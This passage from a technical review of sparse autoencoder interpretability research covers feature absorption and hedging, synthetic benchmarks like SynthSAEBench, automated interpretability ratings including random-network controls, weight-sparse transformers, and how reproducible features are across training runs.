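p₁ + p₂(2 − δ)

where p₁ is the probability that the general feature occurs alone and p₂ the probability that both occur. Every increase in δ lowers the penalty. The proof covers only this one family of solutions, with features at right angles, but that is enough to show that the correct latents do not have the lowest loss.

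They also checked that training leads to absorption. They generated data from four features at right angles in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with four latents on it. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the second feature could occur only together with the first, the SAE absorbed the first feature into the second's latent and recovered the third and fourth correctly.

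Absorption can also be partial. In one variant, where the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent was active at 0.67 instead of 1 when both features were present. Replacing the L1 penalty doesn't solve the problem. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs rather than the number for each input. Absorption uses fewer active latents, so an SAE limited to a fixed number of them can use the ones it saves to reconstruct something else.

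The same pattern appears in Gemma 2 2B. One latent seems to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines precision, the share of a latent's activations that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases on which it is active. A perfect score is 1.) But this latent is not active on "short". A latent specific to "short" is active instead, and its direction includes a small amount of "starts with S". When Chanin and colleagues removed that part of the direction, ablating the "short" latent no longer significantly affected the model's ability to name the first letter.

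Someone who inspects only the tokens on which the general latent is active would never notice the ones it misses. For a latent that represents deception, the missed cases could be the ones that matter most. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only if the general latent is completely off and a single other latent clearly dominates.

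### Too few latents

Wider and sparser SAEs showed more absorption. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows why using a narrower SAE to reduce absorption creates a different problem.

On the same text, an SAE with only one latent, whose direction is *f*, reconstructs everything except the part of "snake" that isn't shared with other S-words. Its average squared error is 0.05. If the direction is tilted about 13° towards *g*, so that it contains roughly a quarter as much of *g* as of *f*, the SAE reconstructs "sand" slightly worse and "snake" better. The average error falls to 0.038, the lowest that any single direction can reach without biases.

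In an experiment with these same frequencies, Chanin and colleagues found that the trained latent did contain about a quarter as much of the specific feature. They call this effect feature hedging. The sparsity penalty doesn't cause it, and a larger penalty wouldn't help here, because the tilted latent is active on the same inputs as before.

Hedging can also happen when two features are correlated but neither implies the other. If they tend to occur together, a latent for one picks up some of the other, although a strong enough sparsity penalty can prevent this. If they tend not to occur together, the latent picks up a negative amount of the other, and the penalty doesn't prevent this. When the SAE had enough latents for both, it learned the correlated features correctly. But in a language model, almost every feature is probably correlated with some others, and even very wide SAEs seem to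 lack latents for many features.

To look for hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent's direction had included part of a feature that now had its own latent, the direction should lose that part. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement along random directions. For Gemma 2 2B, the effect was largest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer and was still above zero at 65,536, the largest size they tried. In one case, they added a latent for style sheets in web pages, and an older latent lost part of its direction. The older latent was for the "rel" attribute, which web pages use to link to style sheets, among other things.

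Neither width nor nesting avoids both problems. The inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE prevent absorption by reconstructing the input on their own, but each is in effect a narrow SAE, so it hedges. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder row and absorption subtracts it, so Chanin and colleagues weighted the inner level's loss to make the two errors cancel. In a toy model with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 produced a nearly perfect SAE. But they also show that a single weight can't always balance the errors for every feature.

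### The wrong number of active latents

An SAE can also have enough latents but use too few or too many at a time. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built data from correlated features, with an average of 11 active per input, and trained SAEs with an L0 of 5, 11 and 18. The SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. At 5, every latent was wrong to some degree because the SAE mixed correlated features together. At 18, the SAE mixed some features but still learned many correctly.

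The damage at an L0 of 5 resembles hedging. An SAE that can use only five latents to describe eleven features can lower its error by mixing into each latent a little of the features that usually occur with its main one. In a smaller model with two active features on average, even an L0 of 1.8 was low enough to cause mixing.

Nobody knows the correct L0 for a language model. The asymmetry in these experiments suggests that setting L0 too high is safer than setting it too low, at least if real features behave like the planted ones. Yet researchers usually treat a lower L0 at the same reconstruction error as an improvement.

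### Recovery at larger scale

These experiments show what can go wrong, but most use very few features. Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. The features had random directions and occurred independently, with 20 active on average. Each SAE was given the correct number of latents and the correct L0.

In the first test, every feature was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a similarity above 0.8.

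In the second test, feature frequencies varied widely, from about 3 in a million inputs to 6 in 100. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered between 7% and 9% of the features, while TopK recovered 43%. The often-quoted figure of 9% recovery comes from this test and does not apply to TopK.

| SAE | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, varied frequencies |
|---|---|---|
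| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

The second result makes sense because the SAEs recovered mainly the most common features. With this spread of frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature occurrences, and the rarest 57% account for little more than 1%. An SAE can therefore miss all of those rare features and lose almost no explained variance, though it is then far from complete.

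The first result is harder to excuse, because frequency can't explain it. An SAE can evidently reconstruct two thirds of the variance with directions almost unrelated to the planted ones. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK succeeded because it strictly limits how many features can be active on each input, which makes training less likely to find alternative descriptions. They don't expect this advantage to carry over to language models.

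They argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, since real features are correlated, so SAEs that fail here should fail elsewhere too. But their data have unusually many active features for the number of dimensions. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so the 19 other active features add noise of roughly 0.44 to a reading that should be 1. With 34 active features in 768 dimensions, the noise would be only about 0.2.

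Those last two numbers come from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which uses a larger and more varied set of artificial data. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of these, 10,880 form trees in which a specific feature can occur only when the more general one above it does, as with "golden retriever" and "dog". Features that share a parent never occur together, and there are further correlations across the whole set. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models presumably have fewer latents than the models have features.

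Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match each latent with the planted feature closest to it in direction, then measure how well the latent's activity predicts that feature's presence. The best SAEs, which were of the Matryoshka type, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained with the correct labels, reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The vectors therefore contain enough information to detect these features almost perfectly, but the SAEs fail to extract some of it. Raising L0 made the latents miss their feature less often but also activate more often when it was absent.

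Matching Pursuit SAEs have a more powerful encoder, which chooses latents one at a time. It takes the latent that fits best, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the search on what is left. These SAEs had the best reconstruction of the five types tested, but recovered features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance, but their latents matched the features less well.

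In the pentagon, for example, features 1 and 3 together produce the same vector as feature 2 at a lower strength. Matching Pursuit therefore picks arrow 2 first and reconstructs the vector perfectly, even though feature 2 is absent from the input. This gives some support to Bricken and colleagues' worry that an encoder could be "too strong", although it concerns only one such encoder.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four SAE types on SynthSAEBench and measured the average similarity between each planted feature and the closest latent. TopK again did best, with 0.64 at an L0 of 20 and 0.83 at 100. The other three types scored between 0.31 and 0.50. Oddly, Matryoshka SAEs came last here but first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own tests, which did not include plain TopK. The two groups used different measures and training settings. The data have 34 active features on average, so an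 L0 of 20 is too low and 100 is too high. I would not rank the types on this evidence, but no type in either set of tests recovered all the planted features.

SynthSAEBench can also test other benchmarks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trains 35 SAEs on it and adds several controls. Some controls are deliberately broken SAEs with random weights or shuffled directions, and one is a perfect SAE built from the planted features. A useful benchmark should at least rank the perfect SAE above the broken ones.

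### Toy networks with sparse activations

To test sparse training, researchers instead put known features in the network's input, train the network on a task, and check which neurons respond to which features. Training determines how the network represents the features, so the experiment tests the training method rather than a separate tool.

The toy networks of Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger are the most encouraging case, because they became more monosemantic without any increase in loss. The more monosemantic solutions had moderately negative biases, which suppress weak interference as in the pentagon, and the researchers used this fact to steer training towards such solutions. When two solutions have the same loss, a small change to the starting point can determine which one training reaches.

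Neurons can also become polysemantic by chance. This happened in the small autoencoders of Lecomte and others even though there were plenty of neurons, and one cause was an L1 penalty on activations.

The penalty pushes each feature onto one neuron, usually the one that happened to respond to it most strongly at the start, because spreading a feature out increases the penalty. Suppose a feature's direction must have length 1. If the feature is spread evenly over four neurons, its direction has four entries of 0.5, and the penalty is proportional to their sum, which is 2. If it is on a single neuron, the sum is 1. This process doesn't prevent two features from ending up on the same neuron.

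If each of 100 features is assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, each of the 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs of features has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so the expected number of collisions is 4.95. In about half of these, the two features have the same sign, so each makes the other look present. This raises the loss, which training can lower by separating the features. In the other half, one feature makes the neuron positive and the other makes it negative. A ReLU at the output removes the negative interference, so the loss is no higher than if the features had separate neurons, and about 2.5 collisions could persist.

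| Neurons for 100 features | Expected collisions |
|---|---|
| 100 | 49.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.495 |

These collisions differ from superposition because they don't benefit the network. Adding neurons makes them rarer, but the number of neurons needed grows with the square of the number of features. Bringing the expected number of collisions down to one would take nearly 5,000 neurons for 100 features and about 500,000 for 1,000 features.

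It is unclear how much this matters for the designs described earlier. The calculation assumes an L1 penalty, while the Sparse Transformer uses TopK and weight-sparse training removes connections. Like an L1 penalty, weight sparsity favours putting a feature on few coordinates, so it could have a similar effect. Gao and colleagues' very wide networks would reduce collisions but might not eliminate them.

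Results for mixtures of experts are more favourable. In 2025, Chaudhari and colleagues trained toy mixtures of experts on planted features, and found that the networks were more monosemantic when they used a smaller share of their experts on each input. This fits *The Expert Strikes Back*, which found that neurons in real mixture-of-experts models are less polysemantic than those in dense ones. However, here too the outcome depended partly on the starting values, since the toy experts specialised in coherent groups of features only when those values were suitable.

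### What artificial data leaves out

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a lower bound. Its vectors are sums of sparse directions, as SAEs assume, so an SAE that fails on them is unlikely to work on a language model. Success on them doesn't guarantee success on a language model, which may also represent things along curves or in several dimensions at once. They add that nobody knows how to set the number of features, the strength of the correlations or the depth of the trees to match a real model, and that real networks may contain structure nobody has thought to include.

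Even the lower bound depends on the settings. If researchers make the artificial data more crowded than a real model's activations, an SAE could fail on the artificial data but do better on the real activations. This is a reason to put more weight on absorption and hedging, which researchers have also observed in language models, than on any particular percentage of recovered features.

The artificial vectors used to test SAEs also don't come from a network. No later layer takes them as input, so these tests can show whether an SAE finds the planted directions but not whether it finds features that a network uses. The toy networks do compute something with their features, but they are tiny, and their tasks are much simpler than predicting text.

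None of these experiments compares the two methods on the same planted features. One could train a dense network and a sparse one on the same task, fit an SAE to the dense network, and use the same measure to match the SAE's latents and the sparse network's neurons to the planted features. The two networks should be equally good at the task, since a sparse network could seem to separate features better just because it had learned fewer of them. Without such a test, the 0.88 for Matryoshka SAEs can't be compared with the few collisions per hundred features in a toy network.

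## Ratings of how understandable the units are

A language model has no planted features to compare its units with, so researchers ask a person or another language model whether each unit makes sense. The answers help show whether the units meet one requirement for a true feature basis, that each feature be meaningful by itself.

### From activations to a score

A rating usually starts with the passages on which a unit is most active. A person or a language model reads them and writes a short description, such as "references to bridges". A rater then gets new passages and uses the description to predict which of them activate the unit. More correct predictions give a higher score.

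The meaning of a score depends on what share of the new passages activate the latent. Korznikov and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o-mini describe each latent from up to 15 passages, then judge whether each of 100 new ones would activate it. Half of them did, so guessing would score about 0.5. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, uses 14 new passages, of which 10 are random and 4 activate the latent. If none of the random ones activates it, a rater who always answers "no" is right 71% of the time. A score of 0.75 would therefore be well above guessing in the first test but only slightly better than always answering "no" in the second.

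In some versions, the rater does more than answer yes or no about each passage. In fuzzing, the rater sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges which markings match the unit's real activity. In simulation, the rater predicts how active the unit is on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. Templeton and colleagues also had Claude 3 Opus grade, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match), how well a description fits the text on which a latent is active.

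Language models do most of the rating because an SAE can have millions of latents. *SAEBench* cites earlier work by Paulo and others in which the models' ratings correlated with people's. It also notes that it has been difficult to show statistically significant differences between types of SAE with such ratings.

A latent can score highly despite serious faults. In the artificial text from the previous section, 25% of tokens start with S and 5% of all tokens are "snake". Suppose that absorption has left the "starts with S" latent inactive on "snake", and that a rater judges 50 tokens that activate it and 50 that don't. "Snake" makes up a sixteenth of the inactive tokens, so about 3 of those 50 should be "snake", and the rater should wrongly expect them to activate the latent. The latent scores 0.97, although it misses a fifth of the tokens that start with S.

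The 0-to-3 scale covers only text on which the latent is active, so it can't be used to find cases where the concept is present but the latent is inactive. Templeton and colleagues found it hard to measure how reliably a latent responds to its concept, partly because unbiased samples of text about a concept are difficult to collect. They did check that the Golden Gate Bridge latent was strongly active on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

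Latents also look easier to understand from their strong activations than from their weak ones. For instance, the same latent is weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. This may not matter much, since the strongest activations have the most effect on the model, but a description based on them covers only the latent's clearest examples.

### Latents compared with neurons

Templeton and colleagues compared 100 randomly chosen latents from Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 randomly chosen MLP neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote a description of each one and used it to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the latents on average, and the latents also got better ratings on the 0-to-3 scale. The researchers inspected 50 of each by hand and found that the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

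For 82% of the latents tested, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent's activity, so most of the latents weren't simply copies of easy-to-read neurons.

It is possible to compare units without written descriptions if the text already has labels, such as news topics or parts of speech. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured how differently a unit behaves from one label to another. For *k* labels, let fᵢ be the distribution of the unit's activations on text with label *i*, and let M be the average of these distributions. The unit's separability is

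√((H(M) − (H(f₁) + … + H(fₖ))/k) / log₂ k)

where H is the entropy, which measures in bits how spread out a distribution is. The result is 0 if the unit behaves identically on every label and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. For example, suppose there are two labels and a unit that is either on or off. If it is on for 70% of one label and 30% of the other, its separability is 0.34. At 80% and 20% it is 0.53.

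They applied this to Gemma 2 2B and two of its public SAEs:

| Labels | Gemma 2 2B itself | SAE with 16,000 latents | SAE with 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

The SAEs score higher on every set of labels, but part of the gap may come from the scoring. SAEs are trained to make their latents rarely active, and any unit that is active for only one label scores 1. A latent that is active on a single passage in the data set therefore gets a perfect score, whatever it represents. The averages in the table don't show how many latents scored 1 this way.

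The score also doesn't quite measure whether a unit has one meaning. A unit whose activation is always 1 for sports and 2 for business would get a perfect score, since the activation identifies the topic, even though the unit responds to both topics. Fereidouni and colleagues argue that such a unit may still count as monosemantic, but it is polysemantic by the definition used so far.

According to *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026), the score's main limitation is that it needs outside labels. A latent for something nobody labelled may look useless even if its meaning is clear.

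The results also depend on which neurons serve as the comparison. Fereidouni and colleagues use "neurons" to mean the coordinates of the model's hidden state, and there is no reason to expect single coordinates in the residual stream to mean anything. Templeton and colleagues used MLP neurons, which are harder to beat.

*SAE-Audit* (2026) used text about clinical trials to compare SAE latents with the coordinates of the same activation vectors and with a third group, a dictionary of random directions as large as the SAE.

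| Units | Pass the standard description test | Pass a harder version | Expert-labelled attributes detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 46% | 25% | 58 |
| Coordinates | 25% | 7% | 5 |
| Random directions | 20% | 4% | 19 |

The last column counts the attributes that at least one unit detects with an F1 above 0.5. Random directions do better than coordinates on this count, presumably because there are more of them and a few will match an attribute by luck. They do slightly worse on the description tests, where having more units doesn't help. The SAE does much better than both on all three measures, so training the dictionary helps.

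### Ratings of networks that have learned nothing

*SAE-Audit* used a random dictionary with a trained language model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) instead fitted SAEs in the normal way to transformers with random weights. If the ratings of the latents reflect what a language model has learned, they should be much lower for these transformers.

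The experiment used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions, Heap and colleagues replaced every trained weight matrix with noise of the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained token vectors and randomised the rest. They also used the models as they were before training. For each SAE, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model described 100 latents and took the fuzzing test.

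With the largest of these models, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped. Results did fall to near chance in another control, which used the trained weights but gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector. The word "bridge", for example, had a different vector each time it appeared.

That control suggests where the good ratings come from. Text already has a sparse structure, since any one word is rare, and a random network largely preserves it. Suppose a token's vector is x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

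Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂)

The directions are new, but the same two features are present at the same strengths, so an SAE can separate them much as before. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy models that random networks can make their inputs look sparser than they were. They did not determine which effect matters more.

Latents from random networks differ from those of trained networks in a way that the ratings don't capture. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely a latent's activity is spread over different tokens. A latent active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight has 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but in random models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. A latent for a single word is about the easiest kind to describe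 and test, so it gets a high rating even if the network has learned nothing.

Commenters in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* made much the same point in reply. One noted that all three random-model latents shown in the paper's appendix were single-token latents. Another blamed the evaluation methods and was willing to bet that good SAEs give much worse latents on random networks than on real ones. Someone in the thread also pointed out that Bricken and colleagues had run this control in 2023. In their random one-layer model, the only latents they could make much sense of were those for single tokens. According to Heap and colleagues, ratings did distinguish that model from the trained one.

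Model size may explain part of the disagreement, because Heap and colleagues also found a wider gap in their smaller models. In *SAEBench*'s test on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, trained weights gave only slightly better description scores than random ones, but clearly better results in sparse probing, which measures how well a few latents predict a labelled concept.

None of this contradicts what Heap and colleagues claim. They say that SAEs may capture much more from trained transformers than from random ones, and that an average rating doesn't show whether they do. An early version of the paper had the bolder title *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, but the 2026 conference version criticizes the metrics instead.

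Korznikov and colleagues used the trained model Gemma 2 2B but limited what the SAE could learn. In the version that did best, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. These latents scored 0.88 on average for how understandable they were, compared with 0.90 for those of an ordinary SAE.

An SAE can still learn a lot under this constraint. The model's activation vectors have 2,304 dimensions, so a random direction typically overlaps with any given feature by only about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting value can still reach 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that value, and the encoder's training is unrestricted. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder at random values, so that training couldn't change which inputs a latent responds to, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. The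 ratings therefore drop when an SAE learns very little, but they are poor at distinguishing a partly trained SAE from a fully trained one.

### Neurons that only look clean

In networks trained to be sparse, the rated units are part of the network itself. Elhage and colleagues had early success with the softmax linear unit (SoLU), which makes the neurons in a layer compete. It raised the share of MLP neurons that respond to a single understandable concept.

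Raters judge a neuron mainly by its strongest activations, so their ratings don't capture the superposition that Elhage and colleagues suspected survived in very small activations. A rise in ratings is therefore weaker evidence of reduced superposition than it would be if those small activations were exactly zero.

### Describing one weight at a time

Weight sparsity makes it possible to rate individual weights, which are smaller units than neurons. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short description can predict when a single nonzero weight matters.

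They set the weight to zero and record how much the model's prediction changes at every token. They then give Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, the tokens that account for 90% of the total change, with up to eight tokens of context on either side. It writes 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as one that checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

To score a rule, they put the weight back only where the rule holds. Let L₀ be the loss of the unaltered model, L₁ the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and L the loss with the weight put back where the rule holds. The recovery is

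1 − (L − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

The inverse is the recovery measured when the weight is restored only where the rule does *not* hold. A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. Suppose the rule holds on numbers, and removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0004. If restoring the weight only on numbers leaves the loss 0.00004 above its original value, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else leaves the loss 0.00038 above that value, the inverse is 0.05.

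The rule's score is the smaller of its recovery and 1 minus its inverse. In this example the score is 0.9, which is above the pass mark of 0.75. A rule that always holds would get a perfect score, because its recovery is 1 and its inverse is 0, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim reject any rule that holds at more than half of all tokens. A rule that holds at random tokens recovers about as much of the loss as the share of tokens it covers, so under this limit it should score no more than about 0.5.

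They tested two weight-sparse models. One, by Gao and colleagues, was trained on Python code and has about 99% of its weights at zero. The other, by Drori, was trained on simple stories and has about 98% at zero. The comparison models were Drori's dense model of the same design and a Pythia model with 70 million parameters. The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | Same text | New text | Robust |
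|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

In the first column, the text used to score a rule is also the text used to write it. The second uses one fresh sample. For the robust rate, a rule's average score over ten fresh samples must reach the pass mark and stand reliably above the level of an uninterpretable weight. The stricter the test, the larger the ratio between sparse and dense models. (A workshop abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the middle column.)

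Chance affected the dense models' scores much more than the sparse models' scores. In the sparse models, 85% to 90% of the variation in scores reflected stable differences between weights, compared with 47% in Pythia. Using other language models to write the rules changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, with stronger rule-writers producing higher rates. The four models being rated stayed in the same order, so their ranking is more trustworthy than any of the percentages.

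Dense models are at some disadvantage because each of their many weights tends to do very little, and a tiny effect is hard to describe. This can't explain the whole gap, since the models ranked in the same order among weights with effects of similar size. Drori's sparse model has a higher percentage of weights with a robust rule than the dense model, but fewer of them in total. For every 1,000 entries in a weight matrix, the sparse model has about 20 nonzero weights, of which 2 have a robust rule and 18 don't. The dense model has about 15 with a rule and 985 without.

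Most of the rules are simple lookups, such as whether the current token is a digit. Some of the remaining weights may be understandable, but not as a short function of neighbouring tokens. One weight in the Python model helps prevent it from closing a quotation too early. The best rule for this weight scored −0.98 when rules could use only the current token, and 0.83 when they could look back eight tokens. A passing rule also predicts only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

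The 15% of weights here can't be compared directly with the 46% of latents in *SAE-Audit*, because a latent has a direction with thousands of entries, a weight is one number, and the tests have different pass marks. Even within one network, the rating depends on which unit is rated. Judged by its activations, one neuron in Drori's sparse model detects verbs of speech such as "whispered". But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found five different roles among the 20 most influential of its 86 input weights, including weights that respond to "thought" and "believed" and lower the neuron's activation. In the Python model, a neuron that detects double quotes has one input weight with a score of 0.99 and another with a score of 0.

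## Whether retraining yields the same features

A good rating shows that someone can describe a unit, but another training run might have produced different units that rate just as well. A true feature basis has to be unique, so researchers train several SAEs on the same activations and check whether the latents agree. Usually the runs differ only in the random seed, the number that determines an SAE's initial weights.

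### Matching latents from two runs

An SAE's latents have no meaningful order. Latent 5 in one run may correspond to latent 20,000 in another, so researchers have to pair up the latents before comparing runs. The simplest method matches each latent in run A to the latent in run B with the most similar direction, so several latents in A can have the same partner. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity.

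Suppose that each run has two latents, with these cosine similarities:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

With the simple method, A1 and A2 both pick B1. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, because those similarities add up to 1.2 and the other pairing's add up to 1.0. If a match requires a similarity of 0.7, both latents in A count as reappearing in B under the simple method, but only A1 does under the Hungarian algorithm. This could happen if run A uses two latents for something that run B represents with one.

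Paulo and Belrose (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that the choice of matching method matters little in practice. They match latents with the Hungarian algorithm twice, once using the encoder rows and once using the decoder directions. They count a latent as shared if both matchings give it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

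Two directions with a similarity of 0.7 are 46° apart, so this is a fairly loose standard, but it is well above chance. Among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to a given direction typically has a similarity of about 0.15.

### How much two runs share

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of an MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Two runs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

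Across nine runs on Pythia, an average of about 35% of a run's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as the number of runs grew, and the best-fitting curve levels off above zero, though nine runs are not many to extrapolate from.

The latents with no close counterpart in another run had lower description scores on average, but some were easy to understand. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. A researcher who trains only one SAE will therefore probably miss some understandable features that they would have found with another seed.

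Two runs shared fewer latents when the SAEs had more latents or allowed more of them to be active, and shared more after longer training. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more latents between runs than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies reported more than 90% agreement on GPT-2, but with smaller SAEs that used a ReLU.

Comparisons of public SAEs can overstate how consistently training finds the same features. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed, which probably helps explain why other researchers had found similar latents in neighbouring layers.

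### Dictionaries of different sizes

Researchers also have to choose how many latents an SAE should have. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) ask whether any size gives "canonical" units, which they define as unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller units).

Stitching tests whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is complete by adding latents from a larger SAE to it. If reconstruction improves, the added latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If reconstruction gets worse, the combined SAE is representing the same thing twice, and the new latent should replace an old one.

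Trying every combination would take too long, so for GPT-2 they classify a latent as new if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE is below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE were new compared with an SAE half its size. One of the new latents responds to "make sure", and its similarity to its closest counterparts in the smaller SAE was only about 0.3.

Other latents in the larger SAE each resembled several latents in the smaller one, which suggests that they combine the features those latents represent, as a sparsity penalty encourages. For example, where a small SAE uses six latents for three colours and three shapes, a large one could use nine, one for each combination of colour and shape.

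Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of an ordinary one. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four to reconstruct each direction. It split the "Einstein" latent into parts that include scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E.

To check these breakdowns, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the latent from a list of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

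Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size of sparse autoencoder gives a complete set of atomic features, and they recommend choosing the size that suits the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist.

Their evidence against completeness seems stronger than their evidence against atomicity. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the "Einstein" latent may also contain something that belongs to no general category. The meta-SAE's own latents might break down further. Their largest SAE had only 98,304 latents, far fewer than the largest SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

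### Different directions in the same subspace

When a latent from one training run doesn't reappear in another, the second run may have missed the information or may have represented it with different directions. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) investigated this with 96 TopK SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token, and was trained on activations from a middle layer of GPT-2 for a billion tokens.

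On average, a latent in one run had a counterpart with a similar enough direction in about 75% of the other 95 runs. A latent counts as stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. In the comparison of SAE types, 52% of these SAEs' latents were stable and 10% were unstable. In the separate comparison of models and layers, the figures for the same layer were 45% and 8%.

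The 75% is compatible with the 42% and 30% that Paulo and Belrose found, because the models and dictionary sizes were different and, for the 75%, only the decoder directions had to match.

Gerasimov and colleagues then measured how much the unstable latents contribute. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Removing the unstable latents barely affected the reconstruction, and when the researchers put that reconstruction back into GPT-2, its predictions got only slightly worse. Removing the stable latents worsened both the reconstruction and the predictions much more.

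So the unstable latents matter little on average. But a latent active on one token in 500 could matter a lot on that token, and an average over all text would hardly show it.

Unstable latents tend to respond to spelling patterns, such as words that start with "Tor", while stable ones more often respond to phrases such as "no longer". Among latents with good descriptions, the word "substring" appears in 39% of descriptions for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones.

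The directions of unstable latents were concentrated in fewer dimensions than those of stable latents, and the main dimensions in one run also captured most of the unstable directions in other runs. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the runs learn the same subspace (all the vectors that can be made by combining a given set of directions) but represent it with different directions.

Three arrows in a plane show how this can happen. Suppose run A has arrows at 0°, 120° and 240°, and run B has them at 60°, 180° and 300°. Every arrow is 60° from the nearest one in the other run, a similarity of 0.5, so no latent reappears. But either set can produce any vector in the plane from at most two arrows. The vector (1, 0) is a single arrow in run A, and in run B it is the sum of the arrows at 60° and 300°. If the activations are spread evenly around the plane, neither set is better, and the seed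 determines which one an SAE learns.

The network may still have preferred directions in such a subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which shared a plane. The other 80 features reappeared in almost every run and matched the directions built into the data. The SAEs also found the plane, but the 20 features in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched poorly, even though each had a definite direction.

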